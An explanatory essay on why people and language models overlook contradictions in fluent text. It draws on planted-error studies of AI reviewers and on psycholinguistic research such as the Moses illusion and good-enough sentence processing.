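# Why People and Language Models Miss Contradictions in Fluent Text

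## What is a locally fluent contradiction?

A text contradicts itself when two of its statements cannot both be true. The contradiction is locally fluent when the sentences in the text are grammatical, plausible and well connected to their neighbours. A reader can then find it only by comparing the two statements or doing a sum. Ordinary readers, expert reviewers and language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) all overlook such contradictions. Here is an invented example from a clinic's annual report.

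> This year the clinic treated 240 patients, 150 women and 80 men. The average waiting time fell from 30 days last year to 24 days, a cut of 25 percent. No patient waited more than four weeks. Staff kept the evening sessions open through the summer. In the autumn the clinic referred three patients to a nearby hospital after they had waited six weeks.

The passage holds three contradictions, and it is worth looking for them before reading on.

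Each of the five sentences would pass in an annual report, but the women and men add up to 230, not 240. A fall from 30 days to 24 is 20 percent, not 25; the writer probably divided by the new figure instead of the old one. The third sentence also rules out the three referred patients, because six weeks is longer than four.

### How strict is "cannot both be true"?

On a strict logical standard, two sentences contradict each other only if no possible world makes both true. The patient count doesn't meet that standard, because the clinic could also have treated ten children. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) thought this standard too narrow to be useful. They counted a pair as contradictory when the two sentences are extremely unlikely to be true together, which is closer to how people read. In their example, Sally sold a boat to John in one sentence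 and John sold a boat to Sally in the other. Both sales could have happened, but hardly anyone would read the pair that way.

Conflicting statements are not a contradiction if the text explains the conflict. *TVIR* (2026), a study of AI agents that write illustrated research reports, counts them as a contradiction only if the report gives no explanation, condition or update that resolves them. Adding "and ten children" to the clinic's first sentence would resolve the conflict there.

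The two statements must also concern the same thing. A report that President Kennedy was murdered in Texas contradicts one that he was murdered in Washington, because he died only once. Two accounts of attacks on Iraqi convoys that give different places and death tolls probably describe two attacks, as de Marneffe and colleagues point out. Under the test in *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), two rules contradict each other only if some situation falls under both and no single course of action can satisfy both. A leave policy for professors and a stricter one for temporary staff do not contradict each other, since nobody is subject to both. The exception that resolves an apparent conflict is often in the next clause, and when the researchers gave their checking model the surrounding text, its false alarms fell from 29 to 5.

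### The kinds of contradiction

The clinic's report contains two kinds of contradiction: faulty arithmetic and a general claim that conflicts with a particular case. Small changes to the report would produce the other kinds.

| Kind | Example | What a reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sums and percentages | 150 women and 80 men make 240 patients | Redo the arithmetic |
| One quantity, two values | An average wait of 24 days in the summary, 26 days further down | Find both mentions and compare them |
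| Units | A wait of 24 days, later "24 weeks" | Check the unit as well as the number |
| Reversed trend | Waiting times fell; a later page explains "the rise in waiting times" | Compare directions |
| Reversed claim | Nobody waited over four weeks; three people waited six | Hold the general claim against the case |
| Order in time | A booking system that started in June shortened the queues in April | Put the events in sequence |

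Researchers who deliberately put errors into scientific papers use much the same kinds. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gives the example of a 2.25-fold speed-up that is changed to 2.5-fold in the abstract but not in the results section. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, grade their errors from subtle, such as a number whose second decimal differs between the abstract and the body, to blatant, such as percentages that sum to more than 100. *Lost in Stories* (2026), a study of long stories by language models, includes similar faults in fiction, such as characters whose ages do not fit the passing years and armies that change size.

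The right-hand column of the table matters because skill at one check does not necessarily carry over to another. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) makes this point about company reports. Checking for a numerical conflict may require arithmetic, while checking dates may require comparing reporting periods, and checking policies may require working out whether a company could meet both. The paper also suggests that such conflicts arise because different teams write and revise these documents over several reporting cycles, so a figure can change in one place and not in another.

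Numerical contradictions seem to be the most common kind. Of 131 contradictions that de Marneffe and colleagues gathered from news, Wikipedia and similar sources, 29 percent were numerical, the largest group. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), 54.7 percent of 331 inconsistent facts were numerical, and 42 percent of those were off by one, often in a year. Single documents may have a different mix, because the Wikipedia figures describe conflicts across the encyclopedia and the earlier collection drew heavily on related news articles and rising death tolls.

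### Errors that are not internal contradictions

Suppose the report also placed the clinic in "Sydney, the capital of Australia". That is wrong, but no other sentence in the report conflicts with it, so a reader who does not know that Canberra is the capital has no way to notice. Some lists of contradictions include such errors. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight types, one of which is disagreement with facts about the outside world. It is better to separate these factual errors from contradictions within a text, because reviewers can be good at finding one and poor at finding the other. In the astrophysics papers that Zubeldia and colleagues used, GPT-5.5, given detailed instructions, found about 80 percent of the planted numerical errors and 18 percent of the planted citation errors. Many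 of the citation errors can be found only by opening the cited paper.

A language model can also contradict itself between two separate answers. If asked the same question twice, it might say in the morning that the clinic treated 230 patients and in the afternoon that it treated 240. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) puts this in the same category as a contradiction within one answer. The two cases are very different for readers, because someone who has only the afternoon's answer has nothing to compare it with.

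Omissions are even harder to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text, then ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers. Seven of the errors escaped every system, and all seven were deletions. One was the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. A deletion leaves no conflicting statement for a reader to notice. If the clinic had reported 150 women and 80 men but no total, even a careful reader could not have known that ten patients were missing.

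The text itself contains almost all the information a reviewer needs to find an internal contradiction, which makes finding one an unusually clean test of a reviewer. Experts can disagree about whether a study is important, but nobody can argue that 150 and 80 make 240, and a reviewer who misses that error can't blame unfamiliarity with the subject. Some basic shared knowledge is still necessary, such as that a week has seven days or, in one of Alharbi's examples, that scientists do not usually call a result with a p-value of 0.08 "significant".

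Finding a contradiction can take a long search even when everything needed to find it is on the page. A text of n statements contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict. The clinic's five sentences make 10 pairs. A collection of staff policies studied by As Sami and colleagues had 1,755 clauses, which make more than 1.5 million pairs.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute the probability of every possible next token. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. These probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers run text through the model and adjust its internal connections when its predictions are wrong. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety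 Report 2026* (2026).

This loop has no separate step for arithmetic. After "150 women and", the next word is likely to be a number, and 80 is a likely choice whether or not it fits the total. A model gets the sum right if it learned some way to compute sums in training and uses it here. Producing fluent text requires much less, because the nearby words already narrow down what can follow.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large pre-trained model continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and an international convention on plant varieties. A model with further training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

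Preference training is a large part of that further work. In the standard recipe, developers first train the model on questions paired with good answers. They then record which of several answers to the same question people prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a single score. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This procedure scores an answer as a whole, whereas pre-training corrects the model token by token. Lambert describes the effect of preference training as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A wrong total lowers the score only if the reward model has learned to penalize such errors.

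Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers in fields such as mathematics and programming, where correctness can be established. They train many models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a model that writes "150 + 80 = 230" before giving a verdict has done the check that readers skip when they read fluently. Any figure for what a model misses therefore depends on the model's age and type.

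### Planted errors and the two rates

Nobody knows how many contradictions an ordinary document contains, so nobody can say what share of them a reviewer found. A planted-error study avoids this problem by putting known errors into a text and counting how many the reviewer finds. Zubeldia and colleagues took 30 recent research papers in astrophysics and machine learning, all newer than the training data of the models under test. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three altered copies with up to four errors each, for a total of 357 errors. Twelve AI reviewing systems then reviewed the copies. Judge models, which are language models that grade text, decided whether each review had identified each error.

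The count is meaningful only if the evidence against the planted statement stays in the text and the study defines what counts as catching the error. Alharbi left the evidence in place and checked that a reviewer could detect each error. If both mentions of the speed-up had been changed to 2.5, there would have been no contradiction to find. Alharbi counted an error as caught only if the review said where it was and what was wrong. The definition makes a large difference. When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether documents contradicted themselves, it correctly answered yes for 76 percent of those that did, but quoted the planted sentence in only 54 percent.

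Planted errors do not always imitate natural ones well. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,164 contradictions into 257 conference papers, then asked people to judge a sample of 50. Only 8 percent sounded obviously machine-made, but 34 percent did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences and so were not locally fluent. That should make them easier to spot, so detection rates from such studies may overstate how well reviewers catch natural errors. Litvak adds that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers.

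The detection rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer reports as errors.

A reviewer can detect every contradiction by calling every document contradictory, or avoid all false alarms by never objecting, so detection and false alarms have to be judged together. In the test by Tan and colleagues, GPT-4o detected 76 percent of the contradictions but raised false alarms on 40 percent of the clean documents. When the researchers had the model review its verdict and change it unless it was very confident, detection fell to 67 percent and false alarms to 14 percent. Across 449 contradictory and 442 clean documents, the model missed about 40 more contradictions and raised more than 110 fewer false alarms.

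Which setting is better depends on how rare contradictions are. Suppose 50 documents in 1,000 contain one. At the first setting, the model would catch 38 of them and wrongly flag about 380 other documents, so only one warning in eleven would be correct. At the second, it would catch 33 or 34 and wrongly flag about 137, so roughly one warning in five would be correct. A person who has to check every warning by hand may well prefer the second setting, even though it misses more contradictions.

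Litvak's best system caught 71 of 100 errors and made 512 comments. He did not measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many of the other comments were sound. Zubeldia and colleagues measured them and report false-positive rates below 10 percent for most systems. These rates are not directly comparable to GPT-4o's 40 percent, because they are the share of a reviewer's objections to clean papers that were clearly false, while the 40 percent is the share of clean documents that received a false verdict.

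## Why do people miss a wrong word in a familiar question?

Psychologists were planting errors in sentences and counting who noticed them decades before anyone tested language models this way. The most famous example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", though most of them know that in the Bible Noah took the animals aboard. This mistake, called the Moses illusion, is the standard example of a semantic illusion, in which people fail to notice a wrong word in a sentence even though they know the right one.

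Erickson and Mattson first described the illusion in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). They warned participants that some questions might be distorted by a wrong word that made them impossible to answer. Participants read the questions aloud before answering, and the researchers checked that they knew the right names. Participants still answered 52.3 percent of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson used statements that began with the wrong name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether they were true or false. The share of distorted items that participants treated as correct fell to 26.5 percent.

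The first experiment used only four distorted questions, but later researchers have found the illusion with dozens of questions and in French, Dutch and German. Not knowing the right word explains little of the illusion. In one experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach asked participants directly for the right word in each of the 40 questions, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the ark. When they excluded the questions for which a participant didn't know the right word, the illusion rate fell from 54 to 52 percent.

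### How partial matching works

Reder and Kusbit (1991) considered four explanations for the illusion and tried to find the right one by elimination, according to *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996).

Reder and Kusbit found that participants were faster and made fewer mistakes when their task was to ignore errors in the questions and answer the gist than when it was to report the errors. This suggests that people aren't simply noticing the wrong name and politely answering the question the experimenter must have meant. If they were, reporting an error should be easier than ignoring it, because ignoring it takes an extra step.

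Skipping over the name doesn't seem to explain the misses either. When Reder and Kusbit showed the questions one word at a time and measured reading times, participants who missed a wrong name spent at least as long on it as those who caught it, and perhaps longer. A third explanation, that people recall the stored fact incompletely, also seems unlikely. Studying the facts just before the test, including the sentence about Noah, made participants faster and better informed, but they noticed no more of the errors.

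That left partial matching, which works like this:

1. The reader takes in the words of the question, including "Moses".
2. The words bring a stored fact to mind: Noah took two animals of each kind on the ark.
3. The reader's memory compares the question with the fact and accepts the match if they overlap enough. The animals and the ark fit exactly. Moses fits loosely, since he and Noah are both Old Testament figures.
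4. The reader takes the missing piece, "two", from the stored fact and gives it as the answer.

People miss the error at the third step because they don't compare every word. Erickson and Mattson found that the illusion disappeared when the wrong name had no connection with the story, as with Richard Nixon instead of Moses.

Comparing a question only loosely with memory is usually useful, because people rarely ask about a fact in the same words the listener learned it in. If remembering required an exact match, it would fail on most ordinary questions. Partial matching is closely related to good-enough processing, the view that readers work out meaning only in as much detail as the task seems to need.

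If people miss a wrong word because the rest of the question overlaps with what they remember, adding correct detail should make the error harder to see. Reder and Cleeremans (1990) tested this by varying how many words in the question were connected with the stored fact. Büttner (2002) reports the results in *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis that reviews two decades of this research. Participants who had to report errors responded correctly 63 percent of the time when the question had few connected words, and 34 percent when it had many. The extra words made hardly any difference for participants who only had to answer the gist. So a wrong word is harder to notice when the words around it are correct and relevant, as they usually are in fluent text.

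### Similar meanings and similar sounds

Partial matching also predicts that people will miss a wrong word more often the closer its meaning is to that of the right one. Many people miss the error in a question about the comic strip in which Snoopy is a black and white cat, although Snoopy is a dog. They are more likely to notice it if the question calls him a mouse. The example comes from *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), which put such questions to chatbots. Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) found the same pattern with names in a Dutch true-or-false test. According to Büttner's summary, participants accepted 29 percent of the statements when the wrong name was closely related to the right one, and 16 percent when it was not.

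Close and distant names could differ in other ways, such as how well known they are. Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) dealt with this by creating the connection themselves. Before the test, some participants spent a few minutes learning word pairs that linked the wrong name to other words in the sentence it would appear in. For distant names, this raised the illusion rate from 17 to 32 percent, about the same as for close names without any learning (30 percent), so the practice had apparently made up for the lack of a natural connection.

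An earlier question can also help people notice the wrong word. Kamas and colleagues asked some participants "What sea did Moses part?" just before the question about the ark. The answer applies to Moses but not to Noah. The illusion rate was 30 percent after questions of this kind, compared with 42 percent after an irrelevant question and 41 percent after a question about something the two men share, such as which religions study their story. Kamas and colleagues concluded that memory compares features of a word's meaning rather than whole words. Someone who has just thought about the Red Sea has a feature in mind that does not fit the ark.

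Moses and Noah also sound slightly alike, with two syllables each and the same first vowel. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, separated the effect of sound from that of meaning. They asked, for example, what famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician who shares little with the astronaut Neil Armstrong except a surname. People accepted such questions about as often as Moses questions. Shafto and MacKay ruled out mishearing as the cause and called this the Armstrong illusion.

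The third illusion, the mega-Moses, combines the two kinds of similarity. One of the questions concerned the impeachment in 1868 of Andrew Johnson, who became president of the United States after an assassination:

| Wrong name | What it shares with Andrew Johnson | Illusion |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Johnson, the English writer | Surname | Armstrong |
| Theodore Roosevelt | Became president after an assassination | Moses |
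| Lyndon Johnson | Both | Mega-Moses |

The combination misled participants most often. According to Büttner, they responded correctly to 91 percent of the questions with an unrelated name, 70 percent of the Moses questions and 51 percent of the mega-Moses questions.

Büttner doubts that the Armstrong illusion is purely a matter of sound. Both Armstrongs were famous Americans, and the surname perfectly matches a question about the moon landing, whatever the first name. In Erickson and Mattson's own test of similar-sounding names, the average illusion rate was 13.5 percent, but the rates for the four questions were 0, 0, 1 and 53 percent, so one question produced nearly all of it. Similarity of sound seems to add to the illusion when the meaning already fits, but the evidence that it can produce one alone is weaker.

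### Attention, payment and other errors

The obvious remedy is to draw attention to the wrong word. Brédart and Modolo (1988) did this in French by changing the sentence structure. Their participants judged statements of the form "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", which put the focus on the name, or "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took", which put it on the number. Other researchers printed the critical word in capitals, told participants not to worry about speed, or paid them for correct answers. The illusion rate fell each time, though by very different amounts. The last column of the table gives the false-alarm rate.

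| Change | Illusion rate without it | Illusion rate with it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name in the opening phrase (Brédart and Modolo) | 34.1% | 9.2% | Not measured |
| Critical word in capitals (Kamas and colleagues, two experiments) | 34% | 25% | Rose from 4% to 9% in one experiment and to 6% in the other |
| Instructions to be accurate, however long it takes (van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 1997) | 32.9% | 18.3% | Rose |
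| Up to €12 for correct answers (Speckmann and Unkelbach, two experiments) | 45% | 39% | Unchanged, at 11% |

The illusion seems to nearly disappear in the first row, but the result is ambiguous without the false-alarm rate. Participants may have seen the error more clearly, or the odd emphasis may have made them suspicious of any name in that position. Kamas and colleagues tested these explanations by using capitals, which they could also apply to "NOAH" in the correct version of the question. Capitals made participants only slightly better at telling distorted questions from correct ones, and part of the drop in the illusion rate came from a greater readiness to call any question distorted. Even with "MOSES" in capitals, people missed a quarter of the errors.

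In another experiment, Kamas and colleagues tested whether people miss errors because they are too busy searching for an answer to check the question, or because the answer comes to mind before they have checked it. Some participants did not have to answer and only pressed a button marked "distorted" or "normal". They took longer over each question but still missed 38 percent of the errors, compared with 37 percent for participants who also had to answer.

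Grammar can also draw attention from an error. Baker and Wagner (1987) wrote short passages with false details, such as the claim that doctors used rats, rather than leeches, to let blood, and asked readers to underline anything false. Readers found 80 percent of the false details in main clauses and 69 percent of those in subordinate clauses, where writers normally put background information. When "and" joined two clauses of equal weight, readers found 78 percent in the first and 79 percent in the second, so the detail's position in the sentence did not explain the difference. People seem to check background information less closely than the main point.

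The payment study tests whether people miss the wrong word because they are not trying. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave participants 40 trivia questions, half of them distorted, with four possible answers to each. One option was always that the question could not be answered, which was the correct response to distorted questions such as the Moses question. In the first two experiments, which paid nothing for correct answers, participants still chose answers that overlooked the distortion, like "two," about half the time. In the next two, some participants gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one.

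With the money, people fell for about one fewer of every 20 distorted questions, but they did not become reliably better at spotting the errors. They correctly rejected 9.1 of the 20 with the highest payment and 8.8 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Instead, they became more cautious and gave more "don't know" answers, which carried no penalty. Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that unwillingness to make an effort plays only a minor part in the illusion.

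In *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, Hsu and Kaiser (2025) ran three studies to test whether a visible mistake nearby puts readers on their guard. They added a typo or left out a word. This second error seemed to distract people from the wrong name, and there was no clear sign that noticing it made them read more deeply. A proofreader who has just caught a misspelling may therefore be less likely to catch the wrong fact beside it.

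### Does easy reading cause the illusion?

Partial matching attributes the illusion to the overlap between the question and memory. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, proposed that ease of reading is also a cause. On their account, people take ease as a sign that the content is familiar, and familiar content seems true, so they examine it less and trust the first answer that comes to mind. If this is right, the look of a page could affect how many errors a reader misses.

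The first experiment tested the idea with 32 students, who answered two questions printed in either plain black Arial or a grey, brush-like script. The instructions warned that some questions might be distorted and gave the example of asking why President Gerald Ford was forced to resign, which he wasn't. In the easy font, 15 of 17 students (88 percent) answered "two" to the Moses question, compared with 8 of 15 (53 percent) in the hard font. A second experiment asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua in the biblical story, though it was Jonah who was swallowed. In the easy font, 47 percent missed the error, compared with 23 percent in the hard one.

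A hard font might help people notice a wrong word simply because it makes them look at the words more closely. Song and Schwarz argued against this using their other question, which contained no error and asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, 88 percent of the students correctly answered Switzerland when the font was easy, but only 53 percent did when it was hard. Closer attention should not make people worse at an ordinary question, but losing trust in their first answer could. In the second experiment, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

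In *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (2024), Allen, Kwon and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, repeated the first experiment online with 52 people. They published their plan in advance and added a check that participants knew about Noah. The illusion appeared again in both fonts, at 92 percent in the easy one and 69 percent in the hard one. The gap was smaller than the original 35 points and only just significant (p = 0.04). If one more person in the hard-font group had answered "two", the difference would not have been significant at the usual 0.05 level.

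The effect on the Switzerland question did not replicate. In *Replication of Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, a separate report on the same data, team member Monteiro (2024) found no significant difference between the fonts on that question. This weakens the argument against the simpler explanation. If a hard font helps with the Moses question and does no harm on the Switzerland question, closer attention to the words could explain both results.

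Larger tests have mostly not supported the wider claim that hard-to-read print makes people think more carefully. In the best-known experiment supporting it, people solved more counterintuitive mathematics problems when the font was hard to read. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the fonts slowed people down slightly but didn't improve their answers. Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017) tested whether a hard-to-read font reduces framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are described in different words. The font had no reliable effect in two studies with 158 and 271 people, but it weakened the framing effect in one classic scenario in a third study with 732.

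None of these larger studies used the Moses question, so they do not directly refute Song and Schwarz. But they make it less likely that a hard-to-read font leads people to think more carefully in general. Hsu and Kaiser's result also makes this less likely, since a typo interrupts smooth reading too. A hard-to-read font probably weakens the Moses illusion somewhat, but the direct evidence comes from 144 people who each saw a single distorted question, and most of those who read the Moses question in that font still answered "two". There is much stronger evidence that similarity of meaning causes the illusion than that ease of reading does.

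### The conflict is with memory

In these experiments, the wrong word conflicts with something the reader already knows. The question doesn't mention Noah, so the Moses error is a factual error, like placing a clinic in "Sydney, the capital of Australia", rather than an internal contradiction.

To catch the contradictions in the clinic's annual report, readers have to compare statements within it, because they don't already know how many patients the clinic treated. They have to remember the total of 240, or look back at it, and then add 150 and 80. A loose comparison could fail here too, because 150 women and 80 men sound like about 240 people. But a single question with a wrong name can't show whether this happens, because it contains no second statement to compare.

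The rates do not apply to ordinary reading either. Participants in most of these studies knew that some items contained errors, but readers of an annual report get no such warning, so the experiments would underestimate how much people normally miss. Other features of the experiments could make them overestimate it. Büttner found that questions produce more illusions than statements do, and reports consist mostly of statements. She also found that people rated the sentences used in this research differently from sentences in real texts on several measures, so the research sentences are not typical of what people usually read.

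## How fully do readers work out what a sentence says?

People who fall for the Moses illusion overlook a wrong word, but readers also misunderstand who did what to whom in sentences where every word is right. Researchers had long assumed that people use grammar to combine the words of a sentence into a complete and accurate meaning. Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002), in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*, argued that people often stop at a meaning that is good enough for what they have to do next, which in conversation is usually to give a suitable reply. Ferreira and Patson (2007), in *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension*, add that listeners rarely have to prove how accurately they have understood.

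The main evidence came from garden-path sentences, which lead readers to assume the wrong grammatical structure before they reach the end, and from passive sentences about unlikely events.

### Garden-path sentences

Most people stumble over "While Ana dressed the baby played in the crib". They first assume that Ana dressed the baby. Then they reach "played", whose only possible subject is the baby. The baby can't also be the object of "dressed", so the sentence means that Ana dressed herself while the baby played.

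Most researchers thought that readers either completed this repair or failed to understand the sentence. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, tested whether readers complete only part of it. In one experiment, 36 students read sentences such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods" at their own pace. After the sentence disappeared, they answered whether Bill had hunted the deer. The correct answer was no, because the sentence leaves open what he hunted, but the students answered yes 29 percent of the time. They answered yes 11 percent of the time when the sentence included a pheasant as the object of "hunted", so that nobody could attach the deer to that verb.

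The students made more errors when they held the wrong reading for longer. Adding "that was brown and graceful" after "the deer" raised wrong answers to 44 percent, compared with 16 percent for the pheasant version. The students also rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and they were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

In another experiment, people read sentences like "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor". They correctly answered that the steak fell 85 percent of the time, but wrongly answered that Harry chewed the steak 73 percent of the time. Readers had understood the steak as the subject of "fell" while still treating it as the object of "chewed".

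Some of these answers may be sensible guesses. If Harry was chewing and there was a steak nearby, he was probably chewing the steak. Christianson and colleagues therefore turned to verbs such as "dress" and "bathe", which don't allow this guess because "Anna dressed" means that she dressed herself. They compared the misleading sentences with versions that put the clauses in the opposite order ("The baby spit up on the bed while Anna dressed"), which aren't misleading.

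| Verb in the sentence | Wrong "yes", misleading order | Wrong "yes", clauses reversed |
|---|---|---|
| "Dressed", "bathed" and similar | 65.6% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary verbs, such as "wrote" | 75.0% | 49.0% |

Guessing could explain much of the error with ordinary verbs, since half the answers were wrong even without a garden path, but very little of it with "dressed". Only 16 students took part, but a gap of 53 points is hard to explain by chance.

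The question "Did Anna dress the baby?" might still have caused the mistake, because it could bring back a reading that the participant had already dropped. Ferreira and Patson describe a follow-up study that instead asked people to recall a similar sentence. Most still recalled that the mother in it had bathed the baby.

Later work complicates the idea that readers simply leave the repair unfinished. *Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024) reviews two decades of tests. In one, Chromý (2022) gave Czech readers garden-path sentences and found more errors even on questions about meanings that no reader would have considered while reading, so such sentences may just be confusing. In another, Qian, Garnsey and Christianson (2018) found that people who answered wrongly had spent as long at the point of repair as those who answered correctly, so a lack of effort there can't explain the difference.

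Readers can also accept a sentence that has no correct analysis. Ferreira and Patson give the example "While Katie fixed the car hit a fire hydrant". "Fixed" needs an object and "hit" needs a subject, and the car cannot be both. Participants judged such sentences grammatical about a third of the time, far more often than ordinary ungrammatical ones. "Katie fixed the car" and "the car hit a fire hydrant" are each fine on their own. Ferreira and Patson conclude that people put together the meanings of short stretches of words and have trouble when the stretches don't fit into one whole. A contradiction in text that reads well piece by piece poses the same difficulty on a larger scale.

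### Implausible passives

"The dog was bitten by the man" has only one grammatical reading and no misleading opening. Ferreira (2003) played recordings of such sentences to students and asked them to name either who had done the action or who it had been done to. Many named the dog as the biter. They had no such trouble with "The man bit the dog", which is just as odd, or with "It was the man who bit the dog", a much rarer construction than the passive.

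Ferreira proposed that listeners use two shortcuts alongside grammar. They take the first noun to be the doer, and they favour the meaning that fits what they know of the world. In "The man was bitten by the dog", the shortcuts conflict, because word order suggests that the man did the biting and world knowledge suggests that the dog did. In "The dog was bitten by the man", both shortcuts suggest the dog, and only "was", "by" and the verb's ending show that it was the man.

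Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010), in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, repeated the test with 72 students and sentences such as "The angler was caught by the fish". After each sentence, the students answered yes or no to a prompt like "Catcher = fish?". They were right for 88 percent of plausible sentences and 79 percent of implausible ones. Accuracy was 86 percent for actives and 80 percent for passives. Both differences appeared only when the prompt asked who had done the action. In the original study, implausibility had reduced accuracy significantly more for passives than for actives, but it did not do so here.

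These effects are modest. Listeners usually got the roles right, and their errors on plausible sentences suggest that some wrong answers came from inattention or hasty button presses. But someone who guesses between yes and no is right half the time, so the error rate may understate how often listeners misunderstood.

A German study challenges the claim that people misunderstand these sentences. According to Frances, Bader and Meng (2018) asked participants both who did what in a sentence and whether the event was plausible. Participants made mistakes about roles but judged plausibility correctly. To find "The dog was bitten by the man" odd, a person must have grasped that the man did the biting. Bader and Meng concluded that participants had understood the sentence and made the mistake when retrieving it from memory to answer. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy-Channel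 Inference* (2025), researchers still disagree about whether the errors arise during understanding or afterwards.

The dispute may matter less for explaining missed contradictions than for theories of grammar. A reader who checks one page of a report against another usually relies on memory for at least one of them. If that memory is wrong, the check can fail even if the reader understood the sentence when they read it.

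### How the task changes the depth of reading

If people read only as deeply as they need to, a harder task should make them read more deeply. Swets and colleagues (2008) tested this with sentences like "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated", which doesn't settle who did the scratching. Some participants learned during the test to expect questions about the scratching. Others got only superficial questions, such as whether anyone was humiliated, and read faster. This second group also read the ambiguous sentences faster than versions in which "himself" or "herself" could refer to only one person, apparently because they didn't bother to decide who was meant.

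*Task Sensitivity in L2 English Speakers' Syntactic Processing* (Tan and Foltz, 2020) repeated the experiment with 27 native speakers of English and 28 native speakers of Chinese. It varied only the questions after the test sentences and kept those after the other 72 sentences the same, which made the difference between the tasks smaller. Both groups still read "himself" or "herself" more slowly when the questions were about the scratching.

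The native speakers answered at least 95 percent of the superficial questions correctly. When the sentence was about the *son* of the princess who scratched *himself*, the pronoun made it clear that the son had done the scratching, but participants who were asked who had scratched were right only 72 percent of the time. Those who spent longer on the pronoun answered more accurately. A reader can therefore do very well on a general comprehension question without working out a detail that the text makes clear.

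Another possible explanation for the speed advantage of ambiguous sentences is that readers pick one of the two people at random and move on. In an ambiguous sentence that choice can't turn out to be wrong, so they never have to go back and correct it. Logačev and Vasishth (2016) compared computer models of the two strategies of leaving a sentence open and concluded, in Frances's summary, that readers rarely leave one open. Even if this explanation is right, the questions still had an effect, since the sentences were the same in both tasks.

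Dwivedi (2013) found that readers' task affected whether they slowed down at a mismatch in number. "Every boy climbed a tree" usually suggests several trees, so a next sentence that begins with "The tree" doesn't fit well. The two sentences don't contradict each other, because the boys could all have climbed the same tree. Readers who had to say how many trees the boys climbed slowed down at the mismatch, while readers who had no questions to answer went on at normal speed.

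Emphasis and similarity of meaning affect the Moses illusion, and they also affect how much detail readers keep about words that are correct. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations*, Sturt, Sanford and colleagues (2004) showed people a short text twice and asked them to spot a word that had changed. People were more likely to miss a change from "cider" to "beer" than one from "cider" to "music". They also missed more changes when the sentence emphasized something other than the drink.

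### Brain responses to a grammatical error

Questions and recall tests come after reading, so to see what happens during it, researchers place electrodes on the scalp, record the voltage that follows a chosen word in each sentence, and average it across many sentences. The N400 is a negative swing in this average that peaks around 400 milliseconds after a word that fits poorly with the meaning so far or is hard to predict. The P600 is a positive swing that begins about 500 milliseconds after the word and typically follows a grammatical error. Researchers usually take the P600 as a sign that the reader has noticed the error or is trying to rework the structure of the sentence.

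Wang, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2012), in *Information Structure Influences Depth of Syntactic Processing*, recorded 24 Dutch speakers as they read questions and answers. Some answers had a singular verb with a plural subject, roughly "After the party orders the rather angry guests a taxi". (Dutch puts the verb before the subject in this kind of sentence.) The question determined which part of the answer mattered. After "Who orders a taxi after the party?" the focus was the guests, and after "When does one order a taxi?" it was the time. The participants' only task was to read for comprehension.

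The mismatch produced a P600 when the guests were the focus. When they were not, it produced no detectable P600, and the same people seemed to miss the error. Wang and colleagues call this the Chomsky illusion, after the linguist Noam Chomsky, who regards grammar as the core of human language.

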